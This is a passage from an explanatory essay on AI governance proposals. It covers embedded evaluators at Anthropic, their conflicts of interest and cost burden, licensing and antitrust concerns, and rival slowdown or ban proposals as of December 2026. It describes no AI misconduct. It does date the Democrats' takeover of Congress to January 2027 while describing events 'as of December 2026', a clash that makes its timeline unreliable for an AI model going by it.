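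Hot Air goes much further and claims that Anthropic and its associates control everyone able to do this work. But The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as its other evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is a large consulting firm that hardly belongs to the AI safety movement. Accenture does have a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it and could presumably hire someone else next time.

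The cost also matters for competition. A $200 million bill is about 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $60 billion in revenue and a third for one with $600 million. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators because it trains fewer models, but if much of the cost were fixed, this duty would be a far more serious barrier than the $2 million audit in the earlier example.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who argued against industry self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies in his newsletter that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a good criticism of the September commitment, which let evaluators publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's editorial control but didn't let them make the company do anything. The November outline would let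 the government block models, and evaluators would come from the government or organisations it licenses.

Licensing wouldn't settle who selects the evaluator for each company. If the company chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it. An agency could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy based on developers' revenue, which would also reduce the burden on smaller developers.

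Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators, but says developers haven't given them all the access that "employee-like" implied, partly to protect intellectual property. The developers' caution is understandable, since the same evaluator might later work inside a competitor.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The voluntary accord that the White House signed with leading companies later that month couldn't force anyone to slow down, though according to Amodei it did support steps similar to embedded evaluators. Lawyers were still advising companies on how to reduce their antitrust risk in November, when Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

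Amodei described his five principles as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". A few hours after he published them, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) connects the timing of Amodei's essay to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January 2027.

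Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that goes much further than a slowdown. It would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban above a fixed level of capability would stop the leaders first and let every other company catch up, so it would be much harder to portray as a favour to Anthropic.
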